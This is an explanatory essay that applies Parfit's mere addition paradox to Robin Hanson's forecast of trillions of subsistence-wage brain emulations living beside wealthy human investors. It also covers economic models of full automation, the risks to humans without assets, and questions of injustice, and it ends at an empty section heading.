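# Rich humans beside subsistence emulations: a concrete case of mere addition

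## Emulations, subsistence and mere addition

A whole brain emulation, or em, is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) forecast an economy in which ems do the work. There would be many billions of them, perhaps trillions, and competition would keep their pay close to the cost of running them. Biological humans could no longer earn wages, but would mostly live in comfort on returns from their investments.

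A standard case in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, resembles this world. It sets a very well-off group beside a second group whose lives are worse but still worth living. Derek Parfit, the British philosopher whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped the field, called the existence of the second group "mere addition" when it harms no one and involves no injustice. He also showed that it is hard to judge mere addition without reaching a conclusion that most people reject.

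### What an em is and what it earns

An em is a model of one person's brain, built from a scan that records the features and connections of the brain's cells. The model processes signals according to those same features and connections. In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson counts an em as good enough when its overall response to inputs is close to the original person's, so that one could talk with it and persuade it to do a useful job. A copy of an em starts with the same memories, skills and personality, and the two lives then diverge.

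This definition concerns behaviour and leaves open whether ems enjoy or suffer anything. Hanson mostly assumes that they feel much as humans do, and they have welfare only if he is right.

A subsistence wage is pay that just covers a worker's running costs. For an em, these are mainly computer hardware, energy and cooling, plus some real estate and communication lines. Hanson said in an interview for Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans* that the wage covers renting and running the hardware, a share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the same type of job. The training share can be tiny, because one em learns the job and all of its trained copies share the cost. Hanson expects almost all wages to end up within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and its supporting utilities. "Subsistence"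 is therefore a slightly loose word here, since an em could earn three times its hardware costs and still fit the forecast.

### Income and welfare

A welfare level is a number that represents how good a life is for the one who lives it. A life above zero is worth living, and a life below zero is worse than nothing. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, describes zero as the state in which it is a matter of indifference whether one continues or ceases to exist.

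These numbers are final totals. A reader of *The Population Paradox* (2005), a blog post on Parfit's puzzle, objected that people feel worse when others do better, and the blogger replied that the figures already account for envy and regret. If an em resents the rich humans, its score already includes that resentment. Another reader made the harder point that someone may go on living only because they fear death, so a wish to stay alive does not prove that a life is above zero. The blogger could only answer that zero is, by definition, where positive welfare begins. That is correct, but it gives no method for finding that point in practice.

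Hanson writes that most ems "can barely afford to exist", which describes their budget. This doesn't imply that their lives are "barely worth living", the phrase population ethicists use to describe how well a life goes for the person living it, nor does the reverse hold. On Hanson's account, ems work hard for half or more of their waking hours, yet they need never be hungry, ill or in pain, and they spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. They are mostly copies of about a thousand humans who were unusually suited to the work and love it. Such a life might have a welfare level of 50 on a scale where a comfortable human has 80. But a thief who copied an em's mind and forced the copy to work could run it on the same hardware, for the same money, at a welfare level far below zero. Hanson names mind theft as a plausible route to destitution or torture.

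Hanson also notes that most people before the industrial era lived on incomes near subsistence, and objects to describing their lives as horrific hells. For the humans in the forecast, welfare doesn't depend on wages, because someone with no wage and a large portfolio is rich. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* puts the chance that human wages crash below subsistence within 20 years at roughly one in three, but cautions that this is a claim about wages and that humans could still live well.

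### Parfit's worlds

Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, draws each population as a block whose width is the number of people and whose height is how well off they are. The worlds below follow that scheme, with illustrative numbers.

| World | Who exists | Average welfare | Total welfare (billions of units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
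| A+ | 10 billion at 100 and 10 billion at 50 | 75 | 1,500 |
| B | 20 billion at 80 | 80 | 1,600 |
| Z | 1 trillion at 2 | 2 | 2,000 |

The move from A to A+ is mere addition. *Reasons and Persons* contains a three-part definition, which the philosopher Stephen Grover, in *Mere addition and the best of all possible worlds*, quotes. One outcome is a mere addition to another if it has more people in it and meets three conditions:

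1. The added people's lives are worth living.
2. They make no difference to anybody else's life.
3. Their being there involves no social injustice.

Parfit's examples show that isolating the two groups is a convenient way to meet the conditions but is not required. In one example, A+ is the world in some century before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, with a better-off population in Europe, Asia and Africa and a worse-off one in the Americas. A is the same world with the Americas empty. Neither population knows of the other, so neither can harm, exploit or neglect the other, and the gap between them is bad luck. In another version, both groups share one society, and one group is worse off only because its members have an incurable handicap.

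Later writers often shorten the definition. Huemer's version requires only that the new people have positive welfare and that the original people's welfare stay the same. He can omit the clause about injustice because he compares worlds only by the welfare in them. But when the extra people are workers and the original people own the capital, that clause may be the most important part of the definition.

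### How the paradox works

Three claims drive the argument, and each looks safe by itself.

- Adding people with lives worth living, at no cost to anyone else, does not make a world worse.
- If two worlds contain the same number of people, and one has more equality, a higher total and a higher average, that one is better.
- "Better than" is transitive: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z.

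Parfit's A+ is A with an extra group of people added, and he asks whether it would have been better if that group had never existed. For readers who feel they have no view on such a question, he offers A+Hell, where the extra people are innocents whose torturers prevent them from killing themselves. Everyone agrees that A+Hell is worse than A, so people can compare worlds that differ only by an extra group. Few could honestly say that A+ is also worse than A, because its extra people are glad to be alive.

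In B, ten billion people are 20 units worse off than in A+, and ten billion are 30 units better off. *The Population Paradox* makes the same comparison with two people, where either Anna has 100 and Ben has 50, or both have 80. The second arrangement has a higher total and average, is more equal, and is better for the worst off. Anyone who prefers the first would have to hold that the best-off person's welfare counts for more than anyone else's, a position that Parfit calls Elitism and that almost nobody defends.

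So B is better than A+, and A+ is not worse than A. It follows that B is not worse than A. Yet most people who compare A and B directly think B is worse. Parfit called this conflict the Mere Addition Paradox.

The argument may seem like a trick, because the people who started in A have lost 20 units by the time it reaches B, although the first step was supposed to leave them unaffected. Parfit answers by supposing that the world was actually A+. It would hardly have been better if the worse-off half had never lived, and a change from A+ to B seems to be an improvement. The same result therefore follows without adding anyone.

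The moves can then repeat. Adding 20 billion people at level 1 to B lowers the average to 40.5, and leveling everyone at 41 gives a world C with 40 billion people. Further rounds eventually lead to Z. The philosopher Jacob Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, gets there in one round. He starts with 10 billion people at 100 and adds people at level 1 until the average drops below 2. Adding 990 billion is enough, since it brings the average to 1.99. Z has the same trillion people, all at 2, so it is more equal than this enlarged world and has a higher average and total.

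Parfit called this result the repugnant conclusion. It is the claim that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better, other things being equal. He pictured life in the larger population, Z, as painless and drab, with nothing but "muzak and potatoes".

### "Not worse" and "better"

The argument so far has a gap, because it claims only that A+ is *not worse* than A, whereas the repugnant conclusion is that Z is *better* than A. Two things may not be equally good even if neither is worse than the other. Nebel illustrates this with Einstein and Bach. Perhaps neither was the greater genius, but if they had been exactly equal, a Bach who had lived to finish *The Art of Fugue* would have been a greater genius than Einstein, and that seems wrong. The comparison is too imprecise for a small improvement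 in one of them to make him the greater genius.

Parfit suggested that A and A+ might stand in this relation. If so, the chain of small steps no longer establishes its conclusion because, as Grover explains, "not worse than" need not be transitive. Z could be no worse than Y, and Y no worse than X, while Z is worse than X.

Imprecision is a weaker reply to Nebel's single jump. If A+ is not worse than A even with 990 billion extra people, then Z, which is better than that A+, cannot be worse than A either. Imprecision blocks the claim that Z is better than A, but not what Nebel calls the weak repugnant conclusion, that Z would not be worse. Many people will find this weaker conclusion nearly as hard to accept.

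Huemer instead makes the first step a clear improvement. He coined the term "benign addition" for adding people with lives worth living while everyone who exists anyway also becomes better off. His A has one million people at 100. In his A+, the same million have 101, and 99 million new people have 1. In his Z, all 100 million have 3. Everyone in A+ has a self-interested reason to prefer it to A, since the original million gain a unit and the newcomers would rather have a slightly good life than none. Even if the newcomers' welfare doesn't count, A+ is better for the original million. A+ is therefore better than A, not merely "not worse", and Z is better than A+, so Z is better than A by transitivity.

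Huemer accepts the result and regards it as one of the few real theorems in ethics. Most philosophers do not accept it, and they have to give up something to avoid it. *The Repugnant Conclusion* (Arrhenius and Andersson, 2022) stresses that the difficulty also arises for people who do not want to maximise total welfare, and that theories which escape it tend to have other very counterintuitive implications.

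Parfit tentatively replied that the best things in life disappear on the way to Z, and that no amount of muzak makes up for the loss of Mozart. He admitted that this view sometimes seemed crazy to him. He also thought Z would be less repugnant if the best things survived in it, thinly spread. Some of them might survive among ems, because a recording of Mozart costs almost nothing to copy. An em on a subsistence wage might have enough good music even if it were short of hardware and free time.

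### Three views, and a prediction

Much of the disagreement about these worlds is about how to count welfare. Totalism is the view that a world is better if it has more total welfare, which ranks A+ above A and Z above everything else in the table. Averagism is the view that a world is better if its average welfare is higher, which ranks A first and makes even benign addition a change for the worse when the newcomers lower the average. Egalitarianism here is the view that inequality between people makes a world worse in one respect, so A+ has a fault that A lacks, though other features may outweigh it.

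Parfit thought that nobody could in practice face a choice between A and Z, because it takes many resources just to bring a person to the point where life begins to be worth living. Spreading resources over a vast population at that level would therefore waste most of them. He did not think this could defend a moral principle, since a principle that gives the wrong answer in an imaginary case is still wrong. But it did mean that A+ and Z remained imaginary cases rather than forecasts, with the groups kept apart by an uncrossed ocean or interstellar distances.

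Hanson set out to describe "what will be, rather than what should be", and his forecast, which he based on labour economics, closely resembles A+. A subsistence em costs far less to support than a human does, which weakens Parfit's practical objection if such an em's life is above zero at all. Hanson's humans also get richer, so the forecast looks closer to benign addition than to mere addition, although it may not meet the conditions for either. Nebel's calculation required 10 billion people with excellent lives and 990 billion with far worse ones, which is roughly the ratio at the upper end of Hanson's forecast. The population in that forecast grows because each additional worker pays for the hardware, so no one has to prefer the larger world to a smaller one.

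## Why humans would be rich and emulations poor

Hanson forecasts that ems would earn about as much, relative to their needs, as peasants did before industrialization, while humans would live comfortably on wealth rather than wages. These two outcomes rarely occur in the same economy. Both depend on the assumption that a factory can produce a trained worker as fast as it can produce a machine.

### How copying sets the wage

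Suppose that hardware, energy and cooling for one em cost $2 per hour of work, and that an em trained as a contract lawyer does work worth $60 an hour. Whoever runs a second copy gains up to $58 an hour, and even a thousandth copy is profitable. But once the most valuable contracts have lawyers, each new copy takes on less valuable work, and the price of an hour of legal work falls. Copying stops being profitable only when that price gets close to $2.

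An em could try to prevent this by refusing to let anyone copy it for less than $40 an hour. This works only while nobody else can do the job as well. Hanson expects wages to come within about a factor of four of hardware cost, which means up to $8 in the example, once ems of about 1,000 different humans compete for jobs and about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds are available. An employer refused by one clan, Hanson's word for all the copies of one original person, would then hire from another.

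Rest also adds to the cost of an em's work. As Hanson told Gizmodo, an em who works for eight hours and rests for sixteen needs three times as much hardware per hour of work as a copy that works for eight hours and then ends, so he expects most working ems to be short-lived copies.

Thomas Malthus, the English economist, argued around 1800 that population grows until wages sink to subsistence, because people who can feed more children have more. Birth control has broken that link for humans. When the economist Bryan Caplan debated *The Age of Em* with Hanson on Econlib, a reader asked what would drive em population growth, since nobody produces ems as a side effect of pleasure. Profit would drive it, because somebody gains by making a copy as long as it earns more than it costs.

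The same reader had also asked what all these workers would produce. Hanson replied, in the comments on Caplan's review at Econlib (2016), that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist. Much of the wealth in this world would therefore be the hardware that ems run on, and its owners would collect the rent.

Governments could try to hold wages up. Hanson thinks a minimum wage would put any place that adopted it at a disadvantage, and that employers would evade it with hidden copies. Limits on copying would need strong global coordination and extensive surveillance. He admits that he assumes light regulation partly because it is easier to analyse, so the forecast of low wages depends on governments failing to coordinate.

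### Why a human could not live on the same wage

A human lawyer in this market can charge no more than the ems do. At $4 an hour, a 60-hour week earns $240, which has to cover the human's food and housing.

In an economy of humans alone, wages can't stay below human subsistence for long, because workers starve, labour becomes scarce and pay recovers. Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, points out that this floor disappears once a machine can do every job. The new floor is set by the energy the machine needs, which could be far less than a human needs.

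A common reply appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain when each specialises in what it gives up least to produce, even if one of them is better at everything. Barnett accepts the principle but denies that it helps, because it shows only that humans would be better off trading with the machines than not trading. It sets no lower limit on what humans would earn, so their wages could still be less than the price of food.

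### Why capital would grow so fast

The low cost of emulations reduces their pay but benefits owners. A new factory today needs workers, who take about two decades to raise. Hanson said on The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, that the slow growth of the human population greatly limits economic growth. Without that limit, he estimates, the economy could double roughly every month, compared with every 15 years now.

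Hanson reaches that figure in two ways. The first starts from 3D printers, some of which can print about half of their own parts in about three days. If making the other half took equally long, a printer could reproduce itself in a week, and if it took ten times as long, in five weeks. The second extrapolates from history, in which farming economies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies much faster than farming ones. Another jump of similar proportions would give a doubling time of between a week and a month. He calls this a weak clue, and settles on one month as a working figure.

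Caplan called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He argued that an economy doesn't work like a printer, because something as simple as zoning can delay a factory, and an economy that keeps doubling every month has to clear such obstacles faster and faster. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the annual growth rate. Hanson answered that the same reasoning would have ruled out the earlier jumps in growth, which happened anyway. That is a fair reply to the claim that growth can't jump at all. But there are only two precedents, and the faster one produced a doubling time of 15 years, so Caplan seems right that the evidence for a doubling time of one month is thin.

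Much of the humans' good fortune hangs on this number, as an example with $200,000 makes clear.

### What happens to $200,000

Suppose a person without a wage holds $200,000 in investments when the em economy takes off. The economy doubles every month, while the investments double every two months. After a year, the investments have doubled six times and are worth 64 times as much, or $12.8 million. The economy has doubled twelve times and is 4,096 times as large, so the person's share of world wealth has fallen to one sixty-fourth of what it was.

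Hanson forecasts that humans as a group will hold a shrinking fraction of all wealth, even as their total wealth rises fast. They would therefore gain enormously in comfort while losing almost all their influence.

If Caplan is right about growth, the holding would earn much less. Suppose the growth rate only doubles, so that the economy doubles in size every seven and a half years, and the holding again grows half as fast. The $200,000 then brings in about $9,500 a year, which without a wage is poverty in any rich country.

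There are good reasons to expect human holdings to lag. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that even today an investor cannot buy shares in every new firm, and that the middlemen in a pension fund take a cut at every step. Businesses that exploit a new opportunity also often need little outside money, so outsiders never own much of them. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, report that private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Small investors mostly can't buy into those firms while they grow fastest. A house is an even worse holding because it doesn't help make computers or robots, and real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans.

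Suppose also that the person needs $40,000 a year for living costs at the start and pays for each month in advance.

| Living costs | Yearly cost after 12 months | What remains of the holding after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Stay the same | $40,000 | $12.1 million, about 300 years of costs |
| Double every three months | $640,000 | $11.3 million, about 18 years of costs |
| Double every two months | $2.56 million | $10.2 million, 4 years of costs |
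| Double every month | $164 million | Nothing; the money runs out in the tenth month |

The person started with a holding worth five years of living costs. It makes them richer only if it grows faster than the price of what a human needs, so they could gain 64-fold in dollars and still end up destitute.

Most manufactured goods should get cheaper, but land could get more expensive, because nobody can make more of it and because land that grows food can also hold computers and solar panels. Barnett describes a future in which competition from machines makes food too expensive for human workers. Trammell and Patel think this is probably a long way off, because owners of land and other natural resources receive about 5% of world income and that share shows few signs of rising. They add that someone can still buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana for the price of a median American house.

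Even if the share stays at 5% while the economy grows 4,096-fold, total payments for natural resources also grow 4,096-fold, as in the bottom row of the table. Humans avoid that outcome only if the increase falls mostly on places and materials they can do without. On Hanson's account it largely might, since ems crowd into a few dense cities and humans live far away from them. A person who owns a home in the country would be fairly safe, unlike a tenant near an em city.

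### "Simon for people, Malthus for robots"

Five years before the book, Caplan described on Econlib (2011) a conversation in which he and Hanson almost completely agreed. Hanson had summarised it by saying that the few future humans who are not robots might keep a high standard of living, while most creatures descended from us would live near subsistence. In Caplan's restatement, wages fall to subsistence for humans and robots alike, because intelligent machines are cheap and nearly perfect substitutes for human workers. Humans still consume far more than subsistence because they own land, capital and vast numbers of robots, while the robots have only their wages.

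His slogan was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon argued that people get richer as their numbers grow, so the slogan means that humans would grow richer while robots stayed at subsistence. Caplan added that if robots have no mental states, they don't consume their wages any more than a toaster eats bread, and humans can enjoy what they make.

Hanson and Caplan agreed about incomes but disagreed about how to describe the result. Hanson describes humans as marginal to the em world. Caplan objected that nobody would call a group marginal if it owned 90% of the world's assets. In his view, humans would be outnumbered but "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge". Hanson replied that humans could own most of the em world "for a while".

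If humans begin with 90% of all wealth and their holdings lag as in the example, they would have 1.4% after a year, and Caplan's shareholders would lose control within months.

In Hanson's world, much of the other 98.6% would belong to em clans, which save and invest for their members. If ems owned all of it, and there were 10 billion humans and a trillion ems, the average human would own only about 1.4 times as much as the average em. Most ems could still have almost nothing, because Hanson expects wealth to be more unequal among ems than among people now, even though their wages are more equal. But humans would be a rich class above a uniformly poor em class only for a limited time, unless their investments kept up much better than in the example.

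### Economic models of full automation

Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived. AI has advanced much faster than that, and recent economic models concern AI labour in general. They treat AI as a quantity of labour or computing power, so they address who earns and owns what without assuming that the AI workers have welfare.

Barnett's argument for Epoch AI uses the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula for how an economy's output depends on what goes into it:

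Y = A × L^a × K^b

Y is output, A the level of technology, L the amount of labour and K the amount of capital. The exponents a and b are positive and add to one or less. In a competitive market a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. Since a is less than one, this wage falls as labour grows.

If a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, and AI multiplies the labour supply by 100 while factories, roads and machines stay as they are, wages fall by 84%, impoverishing those who live by working. Capital owners become richer because the return on each unit of capital rises almost 16-fold, as every machine now has a hundred times as many workers to use it.

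Capital would not stay fixed for long. If it also grows 100-fold, wages return to their old level, because in this example the exponents add up to one. Barnett therefore adds land, which can't grow. With exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, multiplying labour and capital by 100 still lowers wages by 37%. Technology would have to improve by about 58% to cancel this.

Barnett thinks technological progress may well keep wages up for years, since more AI also means more research, but not forever. Even 1% annual productivity growth, sustained for 30,000 years, would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He expects the scarcity of land to push wages down once progress slows, and puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence within a century at about two in three.

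The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a more optimistic result about wages in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). In his model, AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power grows without limit. An employer will not pay a human more than the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, so human wages settle at or below that value. This rule is nearly the same as Hanson's, with computing power as the measure.

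Yet total wages in Restrepo's model never fall below what they were before AI. He proves this by imagining a small group of workers who leave the new economy and set up a zone without AI, where they produce what they used to. If the economy is efficient, this move cannot raise total output. So these workers must already be contributing, and earning, at least as much in the new economy as they could in the zone. This holds for workers as a whole, but people with a particular skill can still lose.

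The proof assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo acknowledges that the guarantee fails if the zone also needs land, because it would then have to outbid the AI economy for it. He expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy, while Barnett expects such inputs to eventually become the limit. The disagreement over whether humans could live on their wages is therefore largely about land.

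Restrepo argues that as computing power grows, human work becomes a tiny part of the total, so labour's share of income falls towards zero and the owners of computing power receive nearly everything. A human brain does the equivalent of perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second. All the world's computers now do about 10^21, and he cites an estimate that the total could eventually reach 10^54.

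Hanson forecasts that the share of income going to wages will rise. This conflicts with Restrepo's model mostly because the two classify income differently. An em receives a wage and spends most of it on hardware, whereas an AI in Restrepo's model is not paid, and its earnings count as income from computing power. In both cases the money ends up with whoever owns the machines.

Trammell and Patel explain that this has not happened before because capital and labour have so far each been more useful with more of the other. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulated hammers, the return on hammers fell and wages rose. Capital has received between 20% and 40% of income in developed countries, with no lasting tendency to rise. If robots can use the hammers, more capital remains useful without more people, and the share of income that goes to its owners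 rises towards 100%.

### Humans who would not be rich

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a gloomier account of the humans in *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* quotes, he wrote that most of them might be "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings", unable to afford the anti-ageing medicine and spectacular virtual reality around them. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, replied that this could happen but did not seem especially likely. She argued that humans would do well if they had some investments, kept most of their property and did not multiply too much.

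Many people have no investments. According to Trammell and Patel, about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no stocks in 2022. The problem is worse in poor countries. They have been catching up because they have plenty of labour that new equipment makes more productive, but full automation would end that advantage. Income per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country started with.

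Rapid growth sharply divides people by their starting wealth. In the $200,000 example, if living costs stay the same, anyone who starts with more than about $11,400 gets steadily richer, and anyone who starts with less runs out of money. Hanson says that people without assets "may or may not get charity" from other humans, and that ems might mainly offer them a chance to become ems too.

Supporting them would cost very little. A 1% levy on the $12.8 million holding would raise $128,000, enough to keep three people for a year at the original cost of living. Restrepo mentions a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out its returns. The money would be hard to collect, though, because capital can move abroad. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would make this easier, since a robot factory doesn't need a skilled local workforce. Suppose an investor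 starts with equal holdings in a high-tax and a low-tax country and sends all new investment to the low-tax one. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax holding takes around a decade to become twice as large as the other; at 100% a year, it takes less than a year. They conclude that only strong international coordination could make such a tax work. Using such taxes to support ems too would be a further step.

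Humans might also lose their property outright. Hanson sees "a reasonable hope" that they will become like today's retirees, whom workers rarely rob or kill. Ems would rely on the same courts and financial markets as humans, so an attack on human property would threaten their own. Many ems would also have social ties to humans.

Caplan thinks this hope ignores how fast ems live. He calculated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human wealth, the risk per human year would be about 40%. This assumes about 100 em generations a year. A typical em runs a thousand times faster than a human, so one human year contains about a thousand years of em life. With 25 years to a generation, the risk is 18%. If a generation is a century-long em career, it is 5%. Caplan also assumes that every generation carries the same risk, but a custom that has lasted for centuries of em time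 may be safer than a new one. He nevertheless expects employers to select ems for docility, and doubts that such ems would pose a serious threat.

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns of a slower kind of loss, arguing that a society which no longer needs human labour has less incentive to care about humans. Property rights depend on governments, which have depended on workers. Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They think power can also come from the ability to cause damage, which may remain widespread, and that it should be possible to design institutions that preserve people's say in the laws.

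Population growth is the remaining way Bostrom's rentiers could become poor. *Superintelligence 17*, from the same reading group, summarises his view that if every new person receives resources from a common pool, those who have the most children come to dominate the population, and numbers rise until the pool is exhausted. This need not happen if parents must provide for their own children.

Human population growth would hardly dilute human wealth during Hanson's em era. A population that doubled every 25 years would need 150 years to cancel the 64-fold gain of a single year, although a reader of Caplan's 2011 post suggested that artificial wombs could speed up population growth. But Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two in human time, and says little about what follows. Bostrom's rentiers fit that later period better, when growth has slowed and human families have kept dividing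 their wealth.

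## Whether the arrival of emulations is mere addition

Hanson once made a comparison close to Parfit's. Stuart Armstrong had written a post on the forum LessWrong about Malthusian copying, in which emulated minds multiply until each can only just pay for itself. In the comments, a reader asked Hanson whether this future was something to work for or to avoid. Hanson said it depended on the alternative, and the reader suggested life now. Hanson replied that nobody really faces that choice. But if one imagines humanity either carrying on without ems or living alongside them, he wrote, the second future adds trillions of ems with lives worth living to billions of humans "who would exist anyway with a similar quality of life", and this sounded good to him.

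Hanson had suggested that Armstrong must think most animals, and most humans in history, had lives that were not worth living. Armstrong answered that he would rather those lives had been better than more numerous. He would also happily accept a future without mathematicians, men, academics or any copy of himself if that avoided a Malthusian world. He expected such a world to offer little individual choice, a great deal of death and possibly a lot of pain.

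Many people would share Armstrong's preference when the choice is between better lives and more lives. Suppose the same hardware could run either a trillion ems at welfare 2 or 100 billion ems at welfare 20. The smaller population looks much more attractive, even though total em welfare is the same. But Hanson was comparing ems with no ems. If the trillion never exist, nobody gets a better life in their place, so someone could agree with Armstrong about the first comparison and with Hanson about the second.

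In his review at Econlib, Caplan imagined reassuring a middle-class American, whose child was destined to earn a subsistence wage, that most humans in history had earned no more. He thought this would make the parent feel even worse, and it probably would. But the example is easy to misapply to ems, because the parent is comparing a poor child with the same child living well, whereas an em that someone creates to fill a subsistence job would otherwise not exist.

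We can compare the two outcomes even if, as Hanson points out, nobody faces a choice between them. Huemer explains that "adding" people just means imagining a second world like the first but with extra people in it, and need not be a process in time. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, likewise says that no person or group chooses which of his outcomes comes about, and asks only which would be better.

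### Five worlds

Suppose the human-only world, H, contains 10 billion humans at welfare 50. In the mixed world, M, the same humans are at 80 because their investments have done well, and a trillion ems are at 2.

World P is a version of M in which the ems have no effect on the humans. A trillion ems are at welfare level 2, perhaps on hardware they built around a distant star, and the humans stay at 50. In world R, the humans are at 80, but machines with no experiences do all the work. The last world is another version of M, in which 9 billion humans own assets and are at 88, while the other billion own nothing and are at 8.

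| World | Humans | Ems | Total welfare (billions of units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 10 billion at 50 | None | 500 |
| P | 10 billion at 50 | 1 trillion at 2 | 2,500 |
| R | 10 billion at 80 | None; unfeeling machines work | 800 |
| M | 10 billion at 80 | 1 trillion at 2 | 2,800 |
| M with assetless humans | 9 billion at 88, 1 billion at 8 | 1 trillion at 2 | 2,800 |

The human average in the variant is still 80, so neither it nor the total shows that a billion people have become much worse off.

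Hanson's comment on LessWrong seems to describe P, if "a similar quality of life" means that humans live about as well as they would have without ems. His book describes something more like M. P fits Parfit's definition of mere addition much better, since that definition requires that the extra people have lives worth living, affect no one else, and exist without social injustice.

The first of these requirements is met by stipulating that every em has a welfare of 2. An average of 2 would not be enough, because a trillion ems with that average could include billions in misery, and adding those would not be mere addition. Whether real ems would be above zero depends on how they live and what they feel, which we can't establish by choosing a number.

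### Effects on humans

M is not a mere addition to H, because the ems change the lives of everyone else. In his TED talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson said that humans would have to retire "at once, for good", but would start out owning all the capital. The ems thus take away human wages but raise human investment income, which on balance leaves each human in M 30 welfare points better off than in H.

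It would be odd if these benefits counted against M. Huemer's notion of benign addition covers such cases, and Parfit used a similar one in his second argument for the repugnant conclusion. Parfit compared a world of two very well-off groups with a larger world, Alpha, where both groups are even better off, at a welfare level of 105, and a vast number of other groups live on distant planets at a level of 45. He concluded that Alpha is better, because everyone in the smaller world would be worse off than they are in Alpha, and the smaller world would be no better in terms of inequality.

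However, Alpha's extra people do not cause the gains of the best-off, because they live in the same galaxy but too far away to affect them. A better parallel for M is Parfit's case "How Only France Survives". In one future, all nations flourish for centuries and the French are the best off. In another, a disease makes nearly everyone sterile, French scientists produce just enough antidote for France, and the other nations die out. The surviving French are slightly worse off than in the first future, because they can no longer import new art, literature or technology.

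Parfit finds it absurd to think that a future in which only the French survive would be better. The other nations would have had lives well worth living, and the French would have gained from their existence. Much the same seems true of ems and humans. But Parfit also stipulates that each nation has its fair share of the world's resources, and that the French do best because of differences in climate and culture. The French do not own the factories in which everyone else works, whereas rich humans might own the ones in which ems work.

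### Humans without assets

Not every human would gain. Hanson warned in the talk that people without assets, insurance or some arrangement for sharing "may starve". In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, he added that the change could take less than five years once it began, so people should arrange this protection before clear signs appear.

In the variant of M, an owner's welfare rises from 50 to 88, while the welfare of someone without assets falls from 50 to 8. In total, the owners gain 342 billion units and the others lose 42 billion. Since the owners gain about eight times as much as the others lose, they should almost certainly be able to make up the loss.

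Hanson (1994) argued in *If Uploads Come First* that wages would fall but total wealth should rise, so everyone could do better. But until somebody shares the gains, a billion people are worse off because of the change, so this is not benign addition. Huemer's argument requires everyone to have a self-interested reason to prefer the larger world, and these people have a strong self-interested reason to prefer H.

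The variant may still be better than H all things considered, since its total welfare is more than five times as large. But its defenders could no longer say that the addition harmed nobody, the feature that made Parfit's first step seem safe. They would have to argue that the gains to owners and the lives of ems outweigh a serious harm.

What happens after the em era is a further difficulty. Parfit set A+ in a past century to rule out worries about what would follow. Hanson's em era lasts only a year or two, and he told his TED audience to worry less about ems robbing them than about whatever comes next. The humans' 80 in M measures welfare over a whole life, so if they have two splendid years and then something terrible happens, 80 is too high and M may not be benign for them either.

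### Wealth that crosses the ocean

Parfit put an ocean between his two groups because inequality that is both known and removable might, he wrote, involve social injustice. The incurable handicap in his other version and the distances in Alpha serve the same purpose by preventing the better-off from helping.

Ems and humans live apart too, but they know about each other. In his TED talk, Hanson predicts that ems will regard humans with nostalgia and perhaps gratitude, but without much respect, roughly as people now think of their ancestors. Rent and dividends also move easily between the two groups. Ems are badly off because they lack money, not because they have an incurable condition, so humans could reduce the inequality by giving them money.

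So the inequality in M is known, and at least partly removable. Parfit said only that such inequality *might* involve injustice, and he seems right to be cautious. If two equally careful savers choose different investments and only one gets rich, the other may have no complaint. To decide whether M involves injustice, we have to know how the ems became poor and on what terms they work.

Welfare numbers alone can't show whether an addition involves injustice, even in the clearest case. One commenter on Parfit's argument imagined a button that would create people who must work as slaves for a few days each week, but who have just enough freedom the rest of the time for their lives to be worth living. He would not press it. The added people would meet the requirement of having lives worth living, and if the slave owners prospered, everyone who existed anyway would gain. Most people will still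 agree with his refusal.

M could be a world of this kind. Someone who owned an em would still have to pay its running costs, and a free em at a subsistence wage earns little more than those costs. The two ems might have almost the same standard of living and might both score 2, but only the free em could change employer, refuse a task, or decide whether anyone may copy it.

Formal freedom may also be worth less to an em than to a human worker. Someone, usually the em itself, has to pay for every minute it experiences. A human who quits a job can live on savings or with relatives while looking for another. An em without savings stops running when the rent is due, unless someone else pays, so its threat to quit is weak.

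Copying weakens an emulation's position further, because employers need only a few willing people to fill a whole labour market. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* thought it would be possible to find people who would agree to be copied with minimal or no assurances about what happens to the copy. The obvious candidates were egoists who would not identify with their copies. Such a person consents on behalf of somebody else. The copy might well have agreed beforehand, since it begins with the same personality, but it is also an egoist and has good reason to object once it learns that it is the copy.

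### Can someone exploit a worker who is glad to exist?

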